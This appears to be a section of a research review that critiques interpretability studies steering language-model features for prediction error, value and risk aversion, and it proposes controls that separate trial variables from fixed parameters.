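Interventions should cover a range of strengths. For a prediction-error unit that carries the whole update, the fitted learning rate should rise in proportion to c until cα reaches 1. Once cα passes 1, values overshoot on every trial, and once it passes 2, they grow without limit. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) shows that testing a single strength can be misleading. One feature in a small Qwen model was labeled as related to disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering,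 the model gave such disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. At a moderate positive strength, it often spoke like a contemplative philosopher instead, and at the highest strength the disclaimers disappeared.

They also compared the features with random directions that distorted the model's activity by the same amount. Behavioural parameters need this control too, because general damage can make choices more random and so lower the fitted inverse temperature. Standard checks for damaged text may miss this damage. Some detected no degeneration in outputs whose vocabulary was only a third as varied as normal.

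### Features that track value and prediction error

Language models are a good test of this algebra because researchers have found features in them that resemble the variables of a learning model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 70B play a game in which it made two successive choices and then received points. Llama played 30 episodes in each of 100 experiments, and often found the best strategy from the earlier episodes in its prompt. Q-learning fitted its choices better than a model that considered only immediate rewards did.

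They then trained sparse autoencoders on the network's activity. The feature that best matched the prediction error of their Q-learning model correlated with it at 0.58. Setting this feature to zero made the network play worse and less like a Q-learner. Zeroing the most weakly correlated feature in the same layer did not make the network's choices less like Q-learning.

Demircan and colleagues claim that the model learns from prediction errors. They don't claim that a feature encodes the learning rate, and their results couldn't show this, because they calculated the errors in this game with one fixed rate, 0.1. They also averaged the errors over the last four steps because this fitted the behaviour and the activity well. Different learning rates produce similar errors, so a correlation of 0.58 is little evidence of which rate the model uses, if it uses one. Zeroing the feature wouldn't settle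 this either, because learning would stop whether the feature encodes the prediction error or the learning rate.

To test whether the feature carries a learning rate, a researcher could find prompts that make the model learn faster or slower, for example by describing the rewards as stable or changeable. The researcher could then hold the feature at its average from the fast condition while the model plays in the slow one. If the model still learns, but faster, the feature carries something that sets the learning rate. If the model stops learning from its rewards, the feature more likely carries prediction error.

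Another of their experiments could test the artefact more directly. Llama predicted the next moves of 50 Q-learning agents in a small grid world from their earlier moves and rewards. Zeroing four features that correlated at 0.75 or more with the agents' prediction errors made these predictions clearly worse. All the agents had a learning rate of 0.1, but a researcher could give them different rates and search Llama for features that encode each agent's rate. The researcher would know every agent's true learning rate, value and prediction error, so there would be no fitting error. Features that track prediction error should appear in this search as spurious parameter units.

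Xu and colleagues, who reported value and dopamine neurons, zeroed the top 1% of value neurons in one layer. This cut accuracy on three reasoning tests by 16 to 40 percentage points but changed accuracy on two tests of factual recall by less than 4 points. They took this as a sign that the neurons might be specifically related to reward. They make no claim about a fixed parameter, and a drop in accuracy can't show whether the neurons encode one.

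To train the dopamine probe, value was measured by having the model finish the same partial answer many times and counting how often it was right. This measure doesn't depend on a fitted learning rate, so a researcher could use it to compare two models on partial answers that each model completes correctly half the time, and test whether the same neurons differ.

Xu and colleagues trained the dopamine probe only on paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 0.3. This cutoff would need to change for a comparison between models, because it could select very different samples from each. If the changes in the chance of success were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.15 in one model and 0.3 in another, the cutoff would keep 5% of the first model's paragraphs and 32% of the second's.

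### Features that seem to encode risk aversion

In studies of risk in language models, researchers come closer to claiming that they have found a fixed parameter. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) offered Llama 3.3 70B a choice between a guaranteed 50 tokens and an even chance of n tokens or nothing. A risk-neutral agent would switch to the gamble at n = 100, but the model switched at about 125, which corresponds to a utility exponent of 0.76 (calculated for this report).

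Amplifying two risk-related features lowered the switching point to about 75 tokens, and to between 65 and 70 at a higher strength. Fan and colleagues also trained a linear probe to tell risky choices from safe ones. By adding the probe's direction to the model's activity, they could set the switching point anywhere from about 30 to 200 tokens, with an average error of about 2. They conclude that probes give precise control over a specific degree of risk aversion.

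The control is impressive, but the probe may not have found risk aversion. Its training examples came from a single model, and their labels depended on whether the model chose the gamble as n varied. Fan and colleagues argue that these labels reflect the trait because a risk-seeking agent accepts smaller gambles. That is true when comparing agents, but within one model the degree of risk aversion is the same on every trial, so the labels mostly reflect the amount on offer. A probe that learned only how attractive the gamble was would also predict them well.

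The lowest switching points support this interpretation. At a switching point of 30 tokens, the steered model is indifferent between a guaranteed 50 tokens and an even chance of 30 or nothing. The best outcome of this gamble is worse than the guaranteed amount, so no utility function that increases with tokens can explain the choice. Steering must have changed something else, such as the value the model assigned to the gamble or its tendency to answer "risky".

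Two controls would help settle the question. One is to calculate the probe's score at each value of n without steering. The score of a fixed parameter should not change with n, so a score that rises with n tracks a trial variable. The other is to train a new probe on the same gambles under two conditions with different switching points, so that the amount on offer can't predict the label. Steering along the new probe's direction should change choices near the switching point without making the model accept gambles of less than 50 tokens.

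*A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) describes a similar experiment with a choice between a stock market fund and US Treasuries. The researchers selected the feature most closely associated with risk aversion and gradually increased its activation. The feature's label, "avoidance and caution in various contexts", is broader than risk aversion. Steering could make the model more cautious by raising its estimate of the chance of a loss, without changing how much weight it gives to losses. Asking the steered model to estimate that chance would help distinguish the two explanations, as would using gambles with stated probabilities. Another control would replace the investments with options of equal risk, one of them worded more cautiously. If the feature still changes the choice, it affects more than risk aversion.

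Zhu and colleagues found that steering vectors derived from a model's own choices worked better than vectors derived from contrasting prompts for risky choices, judgements of risk and written text. They say the link between the revealed preferences and the model's activity needs more research. Their vectors have the same weakness as Fan and colleagues' probe, so the same controls apply.

The most thorough comparison is by Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They built steering directions in nine ways and tested them on four models. The models answered questionnaires about personality and risk-taking, and played two games, turning over cards and pumping up a balloon, in which continuing could bring more reward but also a loss. The researchers counted an effect only if it was much larger than that of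 random directions.

Directions derived from descriptions of risk-taking people changed what the models said about themselves in most cases, but never changed their behaviour enough to pass this test. Directions derived from the models' own choices did the opposite. Their median effect on behaviour was 42 times the standard deviation for random directions, but only 7% of the effect remained in the other game. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that no method changed both self-report and behaviour through a shared disposition.

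One would expect the 7% figure if the directions from choices carry a trial variable. The researchers built these directions by comparing card-game boards on which the model would turn over many cards with boards on which it would turn over few. The first group presumably had better odds, so the direction may represent how good a board looks. A single risk-aversion parameter should affect both games, but the result isn't decisive, because people's risk-taking also varies between domains and a model could have a separate parameter for each game. Comparing cautious and bold conditions on the same boards would show whether any difference remains when the odds are equal.

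Kocielnik and colleagues found a simpler shortcut in directions derived from instructions to take or avoid risk. When they removed components related to wording, quantities and response format, only 32% of the effect on behaviour remained. Removing the quantity components caused most of the loss. In both games, a larger number means more risk, so a direction that favours large numbers looks like one that favours risk. A version of the card game that asks how many cards to leave face down would reverse this relationship, so a real preference for risk would produce smaller numbers.

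A direction can also predict a trait without affecting it. In Yap (2026), *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, probes for risk calibration and for eagerness to use tools explained 79.5% and 79.2% of the variance. Steering with the tool-use direction made the model take more actions on its own. Steering with the risk direction made the model ask the user for help less often, but the model did not do anything else instead. Yap concludes that a probe's accuracy measures correlation, not causal influence.

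This doesn't show that the model has no risk parameter. The probe's examples came from prompts meant to bring out high or low levels of the trait, so the probe may have learned to recognise the prompts. Steering for autonomy had a large effect when Yap applied it throughout, but none when it began only after the model had read the prompt. A researcher who holds a feature constant should therefore do so both while the model reads the prompt and afterwards.

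### A direct test in trained agents

No published study appears to have directly tested whether units that track value or prediction error in trained agents can be mistaken for units that encode learning rate or risk aversion. A search of preprints from 2025 onwards also found no such test.

Suitable agents already exist. *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning* describes agents that judged whether moving dots were going left or right. The researchers set each agent's discount rate, so the true rate is known. Agents that gave more weight to later rewards took longer to respond and were more accurate. In about 73% of the recurrent units, activity built up at a rate that depended on motion strength.

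A unit that accumulates evidence could easily be mistaken for one that encodes the discount rate. A more patient agent watches for longer before responding, so the unit's activity has more time to build up. Its activity at the response would probably be higher in more patient agents, even if it accumulated evidence in the same way in all of them.

A researcher could test this by showing every agent the same dots and comparing activity at a fixed time, before any agent has responded. The evidence and the elapsed time are then equal across agents, so a difference that depends only on how long they waited should disappear. The researcher would first have to match units across the agents, and the scale of activity could still differ by chance. Comparing agents that share a discount rate would show how large these chance differences are.
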